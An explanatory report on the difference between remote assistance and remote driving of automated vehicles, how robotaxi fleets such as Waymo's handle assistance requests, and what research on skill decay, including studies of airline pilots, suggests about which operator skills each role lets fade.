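# Remote assistance and remote driving: which operator skills each role lets decay

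## What separates remote assistance from remote driving

A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to take over when it cannot proceed, so the companies that run these vehicles use remote operators, who work as either remote drivers or remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a wireless link. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice but leaves the driving to the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human driver.

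Suppose a double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car, which can only get past by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car signals a person in the fleet's operations centre. That person can watch the car's camera feeds and drive it round the obstacle with a joystick linked to the steering and brakes, which is remote driving. Or they can send instructions for the manoeuvre and let the automated driving system (ADS) carry them out, which is remote assistance. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard definitions of both terms, used this example to explain them in an SAE International interview, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

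Remote drivers and remote assistants both get the car past the obstacle, but only remote drivers practise steering. People tend to lose trained abilities they do not use, a process known as skill decay. Remote assistants, whose job is to look and judge, may lose their steering skill, or they may get worse at reading a traffic scene and working out why the vehicle has stopped. Researchers have measured little of this in remote operators. Most of the relevant evidence comes from pilots, plant operators and doctors, and each application of it to a control room for driverless taxis needs its own justification.

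### The standard definitions

The usual reference for both terms is the standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, prepared the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization.

Both definitions depend on the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. J3016 divides this work into six subtasks: steering; accelerating and braking; monitoring the surroundings; responding to objects and events; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn or signals. Choosing a destination or a departure time is not part of the task.

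Remote driving is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback (explained below), by a remote driver. In one of the standard's examples, a person stands outside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while a parking feature moves the car into a space. If a dog runs into the car's path, the person lets go and the car stops. This person never steers but counts as a remote driver, because the parking feature cannot watch for dogs by itself and the person does that part of the task.

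In remote assistance, a remotely located human gives "information or advice" to a vehicle in driverless operation when the ADS "encounters a situation it cannot manage", so that the trip can continue. The ADS performs the complete dynamic driving task throughout. SAE International gives two examples. In one, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and signals that it cannot get round them, and the remote assistant provides a new pathway for it to follow. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed.

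How the vehicle stays safe in the meantime depends on its level of automation. Every ADS has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as one city district in daylight and fair weather. When the vehicle leaves that domain or a component fails, the ADS or a person must respond, and J3016 calls this response the fallback. It often ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3 the ADS may hand the fallback to a person, but at Level 4 it must be able to perform the fallback and reach the minimal risk condition without help. A new edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), summarizes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed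 to mitigate risk".

A remote assistant's job is therefore to get a stopped Level 4 vehicle moving again, not to bring it to a safe stop. This can be urgent, because a minimal risk condition may be just a halt in the vehicle's own lane of traffic.

In the interview, Wendling also concluded from the blocked-lane scene that a car that needs the joystick is Level 3, and a car that needs only instructions is Level 4. The standard is less strict. It describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a campus that has a failure, parks itself at the side of the road, and then returns to its yard under a remote driver's control. The vehicle remains Level 4 because it reached the safe stop unaided. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) instead classifies a Level 4 vehicle as Level 1 or 2 for as long as someone drives it remotely.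 The campus example is the most relevant to operator skills because it shows that a company can run a Level 4 fleet and still have staff who must occasionally drive.

### Sense, plan, act

J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the dynamic driving task, but this is hard to tell with some kinds of help. For example, drawing a path on a screen is very similar to steering. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose a test based on the vehicle's software rather than the operator's physical actions.

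The test starts from the order in which an ADS processes information. In the "sense" stage, the software takes in data from cameras and other sensors, locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will move. In the "plan" stage, it picks a type of action, such as waiting or overtaking, generates a collision-free path for that action and adds a speed profile. In the "act" stage, a controller turns the planned trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. People also sense, plan and act, and a remote operator can contribute to the vehicle's processing at any of the three stages.

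An operator is giving remote assistance if the vehicle uses their input only at the sense or plan stage, and is driving remotely if the input goes to the act stage, straight to the controller or the actuators. The amount and form of the information make no difference. People step in where a module of the automated driving system (ADS) is failing or its output is uncertain, so it is natural to classify their help by the module that receives it.

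The operator's equipment therefore does not determine whether the role is remote assistance or remote driving. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has detected something it cannot interpret, perhaps a shadow or a road marking, and needs to know whether it can drive over the object. The operator, who has a steering wheel and pedals, turns the wheel to indicate that the vehicle should go around the object, or holds it straight to indicate that the object is harmless. The software passes only this meaning to the ADS, which then drives. This is remote assistance because the operator's wheel does not steer the vehicle. In the reverse case they describe, the vehicle displays a proposed path in the operator's camera picture, and the operator follows it by hand, departing from it where necessary. The software contributes to the planning, but the operator is a remote driver because they do the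 steering.

Nobody can apply the test by visiting a control room, because two operators could make the same movements at identical desks and hold different roles. Telling the roles apart requires knowing how the vehicle's software handles the operator's input.

Most of the tools in use or under discussion are easy to place on this scale. Telling the vehicle what an object is gives input to the sense stage. Approving a plan that the ADS has proposed, or suggesting another, gives input to the plan stage. German law centres its version of the role, the "technical supervisor", on these last two acts. The supervisor may release a manoeuvre that the vehicle offers or suggest a different one, but the vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would put someone at risk. Shi and colleagues therefore class the technical supervisor as a remote assistant.

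Setting waypoints looks more like driving. The operator marks points on a map or camera image for the vehicle to pass through, and software at the operator's desk may join them into a path before sending them. The operator is assisting as long as the vehicle's planner receives that path and can verify, replan or override it. Some designs leave more of the planning to the ADS. Bogdoll and colleagues describe an experimental system in which the operator marks out a corridor and the ADS computes a collision-free path inside it. Among the companies in their survey, designs ranged from simple approval of the vehicle's own plan to full manual control.

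Short, slow nudges are hard to classify. If an operator has the car creep forward two metres to get clear of a junction, the nudge is assistance when the command goes to the planner, which checks for obstacles and can reject it. The nudge is driving when the command goes to the throttle and brakes, however slow or short the movement, because J3016 sets no minimum speed or distance. The standard does treat brevity as important elsewhere, since it excludes automatic emergency braking from driving automation because the braking is only momentary. But that exclusion concerns machines that interrupt a driver, and no one else is driving when a nudge bypasses the planner.

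### Where the line is in dispute

Even the case of the empty bag has been hard to classify. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that recognising and classifying objects is part of the dynamic driving task, all of which the ADS is supposed to perform during remote assistance. Strictly, then, an assistant could identify the bag but could not pass the identification to the vehicle. They found the point unclear but placed such help under the higher levels of automation, which amounts to treating it as assistance. The sense/plan/act test resolves the problem by allowing a person to contribute to sensing while the ADS still executes the driving.

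British definitions divide the two roles differently. Until 2023 the British Standards Institution (BSI) followed J3016 closely, adding only that a remote driver must be beyond line of sight of the vehicle. Its current definition of remote driving (BSI, 2023), adapted from Law Commission advice, covers steering, braking, removing a brake, accelerating, and monitoring the surroundings "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Someone who watches a screen all day, ready to press a stop button, is therefore a remote driver even if they never press it. BSI's definition of remote assistance excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention, but it is broader than SAE's in that it includes advice to passengers and other road users.

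The disagreement matters most when an assistant's advice sends a vehicle somewhere the ADS would not have gone on its own. Shi and colleagues hold that the assistant must then monitor the vehicle continuously, because the ADS may not avoid collisions reliably outside its operational design domain. They still call this person an assistant, but under the British wording the same person is a driver if the purpose of the monitoring is to let them stop the vehicle in time. Outside Britain, FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, still gives SAE's older definition as the current consensus.

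The term "remote intervention" has no settled meaning. Wolf and three co-authors used it in 2025 for actions that override the ADS but are neither driving nor assistance, such as releasing a vehicle to start, ordering a safe stop, switching the ADS off or sounding the horn. Wolf's later framework with Shi drops the category and gives switching the system off because of a defect as an example of assistance that the operator initiates. The term is broader in French law. According to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, it includes activating the system, ordering or changing a manoeuvre, acknowledging a manoeuvre that the system proposes, and altering the route. Much of that is remote assistance in SAE's terms, though France allows only holders of a driving licence to do it. At the United Nations, a working group on ADS rules could not agree on definitions of "remote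 intervention" and "remote interaction". A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would explain that the two terms were never meant to differ, and that both refer to support for an ADS that keeps the entire dynamic driving task.

### What each role exercises

None of these definitions was written with skills in mind. Shi and colleagues explicitly do not address what skills and training remote operators need, or whether these needs differ between the two roles. Their test classifies an operator by what happens inside the vehicle, but skill depends on what the operator does and how often.

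Three operator skills are at risk of decay. Vehicle-control skill is the perceptual and motor ability to steer, brake and place a vehicle accurately. Situation awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Diagnosis is working out why the vehicle has stopped or misread a scene, and how to resolve the problem. The first two correspond fairly well to subtasks in J3016. Diagnosis is not on the standard's list, because the driver of an ordinary car has no ADS to diagnose.

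| Ability | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-control skill | In constant use while the person steers and brakes | Not called on; the ADS steers and brakes |
| Situation awareness | Needed before taking control and at every moment afterwards | Needed for each request, and while watching a manoeuvre |
| Diagnosis | Useful, but the driver can often get past the obstacle without it | Central, because the advice has to fit what the ADS got wrong |

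The last row is an inference from how the two jobs are structured. In the blocked-lane scene, a remote driver can steer round the double-parked vehicle without knowing why the car stopped. A remote assistant may send an instruction that changes nothing if they don't know whether the software mistook the obstacle for a queue of traffic, or recognised it correctly but would not cross the double yellow line. German rules require some of this diagnosis. After a vehicle has brought itself to a minimal risk condition, the technical supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary before the vehicle leaves that state.

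The table describes typical cases, and a job title is only a rough guide to what a person practises. J3016 assigns roles by what people are supposed to do, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The person with the key fob is a remote driver but gets no steering practice. The assistant who gives advice through a steering wheel does turn a wheel, but the wheel does not directly control the car. The assistant therefore has no drift to notice or error to correct, and the movements probably would not maintain vehicle-control skill. A British remote driver who only monitors belongs, in terms of practice, in the right-hand column for that skill.

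### Lost skill, missing skill and missing information

Suppose the operator in the blocked-lane scene is an assistant who, unusually, has to take the joystick and clips the mirror of the double-parked vehicle. There are at least three possible explanations. The assistant may once have driven remotely with ease but lost the skill after two years of only giving advice, which would be skill decay. The assistant may never have learned to steer by camera picture, so there was no skill to decay. Or the assistant may have steered well but the mirror was outside the camera's view, so a driver in full practice would have hit it too.

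The three accidents look the same from outside but need different remedies. Refresher sessions help an operator whose skills have decayed. An operator who never acquired the skill needs proper initial training, and a refresher will do little good. An operator who lacked information needs another camera, a better display or a few more seconds to look, because joystick practice can't provide the missing information.

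Skill decay, incomplete learning and missing information also take different evidence to establish. To show decay, a researcher has to know that people could do the task to some standard, and then test them again after a retention interval, the time between the last practice of a skill and its next use or test. A comparison group that kept practising helps. A single poor score can't establish decay. Newcomers' mistakes in remote driving show how hard the skill is to acquire, and experienced operators who falter in the first seconds after a camera picture appears may not have seen enough yet. Missing information is the easiest of the three to check, because a researcher can supply the missing fact and see whether performance recovers at once.

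In practice the causes can mix. An operator whose scene-reading has faded will probably also take longer to pick up missing facts, so both problems may contribute to a slow start. Mistakes about the cause seem most likely in diagnosis. A remote assistant could work for years without meeting a particular kind of failure, and a wrong answer on the first encounter would look like skill decay even though the operator had never learned to recognise that failure.

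## How a remote assistance session works in a robotaxi fleet

Most of what outsiders know about remote assistants' daily work comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. His office published them as one file, which opens with the reply from Aurora, a company that runs driverless trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The longest reply came from Ryan McNamara, head of operations at the robotaxi company Waymo. McNamara's letter and Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an illustrated explanation of the same job under another name, together give enough detail to follow one session from start to finish.

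The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, for a senator who was investigating them. The closest thing to an outside check is a 2025 audit of Waymo's programme by TÜV SÜD, a certification firm whose auditors spent several days at one of the centres. Waymo says the auditors also examined whether the work was remote assistance rather than remote driving and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice.

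### From request to answer

In one of Waymo's examples, a car approaches roadworks where the cones are in an unusual pattern, and the ADS sends a request for a person to confirm which lane they are meant to close. Waymo designed the ADS to send a request whenever more context might help, even if it could proceed confidently without it. The ADS has to avoid imminent collisions on its own.

Waymo's software passes the request to an available assistant who is certified for that type of question. The simplest tasks include checking whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean, and the most complex include suggesting a path round an obstacle. Each assistant's account gives access only to the tools that their certificates cover. The assistant may be in Arizona, Michigan or either of two cities in the Philippines. The Event Response Team, a group of senior assistants who all work in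 the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

The assistant sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the ADS has detected around the car. By comparing the two, the assistant may notice something the software has missed. They can also rewind the recording to see what happened just before the request.

In the case of the cones, the assistant only has to say which lane is closed. In other cases, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to evaluate. In an example from Waymo, a truck needs to get past on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, so the assistant's guidance helps the car make more room than it would on its own.

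Waymo says the answer reaches the car, on average, within "a matter of seconds" of the request, including the time the assistant takes to look and respond, but gives no exact figure. The ADS keeps using its sensors in the meantime, because the scene may change before the answer arrives.

The ADS then checks the suggestion against the current surroundings and may follow, delay or reject it. McNamara describes a recorded case in which the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. If a car stops and cannot resume driving, Waymo's roadside staff retrieve it.

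This check does not catch every bad answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' letters, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Software that can check whether a path is clear may be unable to check whether an assistant has described the scene correctly.

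Once the car proceeds, the assistant returns to a common pool and waits for the next request, which usually comes from a different vehicle on a different street.

### Requests that resolve themselves

McNamara writes that the automated driving system resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant replies. For example, a car that has requested help with traffic cones may roll a little closer and get a better view, or the vehicle ahead may drive through and show a usable path.

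Waymo has not published the exact share of requests that disappear before an assistant answers, or said how many of these an assistant had already opened. Assistants get no practice from a request that disappears before anyone sees it. If it disappears while an assistant is studying the cameras, the assistant has practised reading a scene but not committing to an answer, and may never learn whether the answer would have been right.

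The remaining requests are probably harder than average, since the vehicle could not resolve them with a few more seconds of sensor data. If so, assistants see a sample of traffic with fewer easy cases, which would be good practice for their judgment if enough of these requests reach each person.

### Questions, approvals and paths

All seven companies told Markey that the ADS makes the final decision on whether to follow an assistant's suggestion. The companies ask their assistants for different kinds of input.

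Waymo's cone question is closed, meaning that the assistant picks from a short list of possible answers. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, the vehicle proposes a driving choice that may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour, and the assistant approves it or suggests something else. Motional's robotaxis work similarly. The vehicle stops safely and sends its proposed plan with the request. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a congested pick-up area instead of waiting for it to clear.

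Approving a plan is probably quicker than making one, and may involve less thought. To draw a path, an assistant must first work out where the vehicle could go, but an assistant can accept a plausible plan without doing that work. Neither company gave the share of plans that its assistants approve unchanged, so how often this happens is unknown.

Zoox, whose assistants are called tacticians, also uses suggested paths. A tactician can see and hear what the ADS perceives and can see what it plans to do next. Waymo's descriptions of its display mention what the car perceives but not what it plans to do. The difference could be important for diagnosis. If a car has stopped behind a delivery van, a display of its surroundings can show that the software has detected the van, but only a display of its plans can show that the car will wait until the van moves.

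Aurora's assistants give trucks context, such as information about an unusual road closure. Interiano compares them with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Nuro says its assistants provide "limited, structured input" but gives no examples.

Tesla gives its operators the widest range of actions. They can advise the vehicle, change its path, move its destination or waypoints, lock and unlock the doors, restart its systems and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it at low speed. Tesla's assistants must therefore occasionally drive remotely, a skill they can lose. May Mobility's assistants never use that skill at work because they have no access to the controls.

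### Who watches between requests

Waymo's assistants do not watch a vehicle or group of vehicles in case something goes wrong. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejects Markey's comparison of them to aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns them to it.

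Zoox, by contrast, says its tacticians monitor its robotaxis but become involved in a vehicle's decisions only when the ADS sends a request. The company does not explain what this monitoring involves. A tactician who follows a car's cameras would already know something about the scene when a request came, but one who watches dots on a map would know little more than a counterpart at Waymo. Even a tactician who watches closely would probably not be a remote driver under the British definition, because Zoox says tacticians do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision.

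### How much driving there is for each assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a statement from the same day as the letter, reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. The fleet then had about 3,000 vehicles (McNamara's figure was "over 3,000"). Each week it drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides.

A week has 168 hours, so 70 people on duty around the clock amount to 11,760 assistant-hours. Simple division gives three ratios:

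- 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 assistants ≈ 43 vehicles per assistant on duty
- 4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 hours ≈ 340 miles per assistant-hour
- 400,000 trips ÷ 11,760 hours ≈ 34 trips per assistant-hour

These ratios show how many miles the fleet drives per assistant, but not how often that driving leads to a request. The number of requests per assistant-hour is 340 multiplied by the number of requests per mile, which Waymo has not disclosed. If the ADS sent one request every 10 miles, each assistant would get 34 an hour. At one every 1,000 miles, each would get one about every three hours. The request rate cannot be inferred from the size of the staff either, because a company needs spare people for busy periods and in case a centre fails. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could handle about one request for every two miles the fleet drove.

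McNamara writes that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but treats the figures as a trade secret. He also argues that the raw number is a poor measure of ADS performance, since most requests resolve themselves and the rate per mile has fallen over time. He may be right about the software, but measuring how often assistants practise would require the number of requests that each assistant answers, broken down by type.

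The other companies also declined to say how often they use remote assistance, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey made the refusal of all seven its first finding. Aurora replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that its figures change too quickly and could mislead without a standard measure. Tesla did not address the question in its published reply. Motional gave the share of one type of request, but no total.

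### What newer figures add

Waymo's fleet has grown since February. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown from September, when Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas. The ten largest fleets on that list total more than 3,600 vehicles, including over 1,200 in San Francisco. Dividing this total by February's figure of 70 assistants would not give a reliable ratio of vehicles to assistants, because Waymo expects to adjust its staffing as the request rate changes.

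Data from California come closer to showing how often vehicles request remote assistance. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, requires companies to report "stoppage events". Under CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a stop counts if the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help and the stop lasts at least 30 seconds for fleet totals, or two minutes for reports on individual incidents. San Francisco's transport agencies had suggested that reports of every call for remote assistance could be helpful. Waymo, Zoox and the former robotaxi company Cruise wanted to report only the stopped cars that someone had to retrieve manually.

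Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in California from July to September 2026, or about 4 per 100 rides and 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Hubbard does not give a minimum length for these stops. If they follow the CPUC's definition, they exclude requests that an assistant answered quickly, that came from moving cars or that the ADS resolved by itself. In that case, the full request rate is almost certainly much higher.

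The definition can also inflate the count because timing starts when the vehicle first halts, even if the halt was routine. A car that queues for 25 seconds and then waits 10 seconds for an answer therefore qualifies at the 30-second level. Waymo has also objected that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed the help it got.

In Hubbard's figures, Waymo's California rides fell by 3% between the second and third quarters while its miles rose by 18%, because the cars drove more without passengers. Stops per mile stayed the same, so the 340 miles per assistant-hour are a better guide to an assistant's workload than the 34 trips. The flat rate doesn't quite fit Waymo's account of falling requests per mile, but two quarters are a short period, and longer stops need not follow the same trend as requests in general.

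The only equivalent figure for Zoox is a rough one. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, an independent index of the California filings, lists 935 stoppage incidents in driverless service and 50,433 trip records for the second quarter of 2026, or just under 2 incidents per 100 trip records. The incidents all lasted at least two minutes, and the trip records can include rides that never took place, so the figure does not show that Zoox's cars need less help than Waymo's.

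### When requests come all at once

Requests can also come in bursts that an hourly average doesn't show. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) later told the CPUC that its ADS treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases sends an assistant a request to confirm that it may go, then waits for the answer. The usual reassurance that most requests resolve themselves was of limited use in these cases.

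The cars coped at first and crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to a company statement in iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. From about 5 pm, however, requests far exceeded their normal volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

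Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

The assistants on duty that evening probably answered much the same question repeatedly, which gives more practice in responding quickly than in diagnosing problems. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them.

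### What an assistant does in a shift

A typical Waymo shift lasts nine hours, such as 5 am to 2 pm. In that time, the fleet drives about 3,060 miles per assistant. If California's rate of stops applied everywhere, each assistant would handle about 15 stops per shift, or one every 36 minutes, plus an unknown number of shorter requests. This estimate is rough because it combines staffing from February with stops from later in the year and spreads the work evenly over people with different certificates.

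In each session the assistant assesses an unfamiliar street from camera images, compares it with what the ADS has detected, gives an answer and moves on. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, so they practise doing this quickly. How much diagnosis they do depends on their certificate. An assistant who mainly checks whether cabins are clean could work a busy shift without having to judge a blocked street.

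The assistant never steers, brakes or accelerates in ordinary work, never has to react in time to prevent a collision, and does not follow a trip from start to finish. The Event Response Team has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move slowly off a fast road, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. When a Waymo car needs a human driver, a member of the roadside staff travels to it and drives it, so roadside staff still practise vehicle control.

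## How physical and mental skills fade without use

A Waymo remote assistant never steers a car at work, and may go a long time without seeing a particular kind of blocked street. How much this lack of practice matters depends on how quickly people lose skills they don't use. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1900s. They began with typing and juggling, and later studied soldiers, medical students and pilots.

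### How researchers measure a loss

Researchers compare people's scores at the end of training with their scores after a retention interval, and express the change as a standardised difference, *d*:

*d* = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose trainee remote drivers average 80 points on a steering test when their course ends, with a standard deviation of 10, and average 72 points six months later. Then *d* = (72 − 80) ÷ 10 = −0.8, where the minus sign indicates a loss. Because *d* is in standard deviations, researchers can compare the change on a test scored in points with the change on one scored in centimetres.

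If all the trainees finish at nearly the same level, the standard deviation is small and even a slight drop gives a large *d*, so a large *d* does not necessarily mean that people have forgotten most of what they learned. The value also depends on the formula. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, simulated three formulas, which gave average losses of 1.07, 1.62 and 2.59 standard deviations when scores before and after the gap were closely correlated. Figures from different reviews are therefore only roughly comparable.

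Relearning can hide how much skill a person lost during a break. In an experiment published in 1906, the psychologist Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then practised again for 11 days. People in these early studies usually restarted below their old level but got back to it faster than they had first reached it. If a researcher averages ten attempts after the break, the later attempts raise the score, so Tatel used only the first attempt wherever a study reported it separately. The first attempt also matters most when a remote assistant has to take the joystick without warning.

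The test should also resemble the training, because a remote driver who trained on one type of car and takes the test on another may score worse without having forgotten anything.

### What the large reviews found

The best-known review, a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. According to Tatel's summary, people lost almost no skill within a day of training but more than one standard deviation after more than a year without practice. The summary gives two slightly different sets of values for this change (*d*): −0.01 and −1.40 in the text, and 0.02 and −1.27 in a table.

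Arthur and colleagues also compared physical tasks, which need strength, endurance or coordination, with cognitive tasks, which need perception, problem-solving or decisions. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. In a smaller meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in 2013, performance fell by 0.35 standard deviations on mainly cognitive tasks but improved by 0.23 on mainly physical ones over the gap in practice. These comparisons are the main statistical support for the common claim that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

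In the 1998 review, about half of the data points came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year. The average loss did not grow steadily with the length of the gap. It was about 1.0 for gaps of one to seven days, 0.65 for one to three months and 1.4 for three to six months. Longer disuse does not restore a skill, so the dip probably reflects differences in the tasks tested at each interval.

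Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, who supervised the dissertation, later published a much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025). It covers 1,344 values of *d* from 457 reports and treats time as a continuous variable, so it can estimate the loss per month. The last column of the table below comes from the dissertation, which used nearly the same data.

| How the study scored the task | Loss per month, in standard deviations | Time to lose half of what training had added | Time to lose one standard deviation |
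|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | About 6.5 months | 9 to 12 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | About 13 months | 12 to 15 months |
| A mix of both | 0.06 | About 11 months | 6 to 9 months |

A loss of one standard deviation would move someone who finished training in the middle of the group down to about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores, and someone at the 90th percentile down to about the 61st.

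These figures are averages over very different tasks. In the dissertation, the length of the gap accounted for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy between studies, and 5% of the variation in speed. Only 14 of the 493 retention intervals exceeded a year, and 44% were shorter than a week. A company that used the first row to schedule refresher courses for remote drivers every six months would be relying on an average that may not fit remote driving.

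The larger review also cannot show whether judgement fades faster than vehicle control, because it left out most judgement tasks. Tatel defined a procedural skill as a learned action with a non-verbal motor component, and so excluded tests in which people only describe a procedure or recognise the right answer. Tatel also excluded visual search and letter detection, which had appeared in earlier meta-analyses. Under this definition, steering a car by camera picture would count as a procedural skill, but deciding from the picture which lane the cones close would not, even though a remote assistant clicks a mouse to answer.

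### What slows the loss

The traditional remedy is overlearning, which means continuing to train after first meeting the required standard. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found that it improved later performance by a moderate 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they reviewed did not report enough to show how much overlearning had taken place. Tatel suspects that the benefit comes from reaching a stage where the task takes little attention. Soldiers who repeatedly strip and reassemble a rifle may reach that stage, but most people on training courses do not.

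Occasional use also seems to help people retain skills. Tatel found that performance on tasks scored for accuracy declined by about 0.06 standard deviations less per month when people had infrequent chances to perform during the gap. The measure was crude, because those chances included access to a simulator, whether or not the medical students used it, and having taken an earlier test. If the effect is real, Tesla's operators, who drive remotely only as a last resort, should keep more of the skill than people who trained but never use it.

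Skill loss also depended on the kind of task. Accuracy fell faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on medical, sporting, military or transport tasks, and tasks with more separate steps faded slightly more slowly than simple ones. Tatel found that people retained continuous tasks, such as keeping a pointer on a moving target, better than fixed sequences with a clear end, but only in studies that scored speed and accuracy together. Tatel also pointed out that a continuous task gives people more chances to relearn during the test. Older reviews had concluded more broadly that people retain continuous tasks better, which would suggest that steering skill fades relatively slowly.

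### Airline pilots without their automation

The closest parallel to a remote operator is an airline pilot who supervises automated systems for most of a flight. Earlier work looked at pilots who stopped flying completely. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

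Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether the same split appears in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, including 623 in the previous year. Each spent about five hours in a full simulator at a NASA research centre, flying to an airport that most of them did not know. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

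To test hand-flying, the researchers removed automation in stages. Pilots flew an arrival first with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, and finally by hand without it. With both aids off, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, the numbers were 0, 4 and 1, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect of automation on errors during the arrival. The weakest hand-flying came after an aborted landing, when pilots had a lot to do at once. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues judged the pilots somewhat rusty but largely competent.

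The pilots did worse at navigation. A modern airliner's flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each leg automatically. The researchers had the pilots do this themselves with older equipment that picks up signals from radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to operate the equipment. They made mistakes later, when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four pilots did not set the final approach course, three descended below the permitted minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after the aborted landing. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the navigation errors the researchers counted.

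The last test most resembled a remote assistant's diagnosis of a stuck vehicle. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then introduced three faults: a slow altimeter, a skewed heading indicator and, finally, a blockage that made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| Fault | Noticed that something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
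|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| False airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but many followed the faulty instrument anyway. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice before they resolved the problem, while the other half set it off between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who said they practised such problems in their regular refresher training did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

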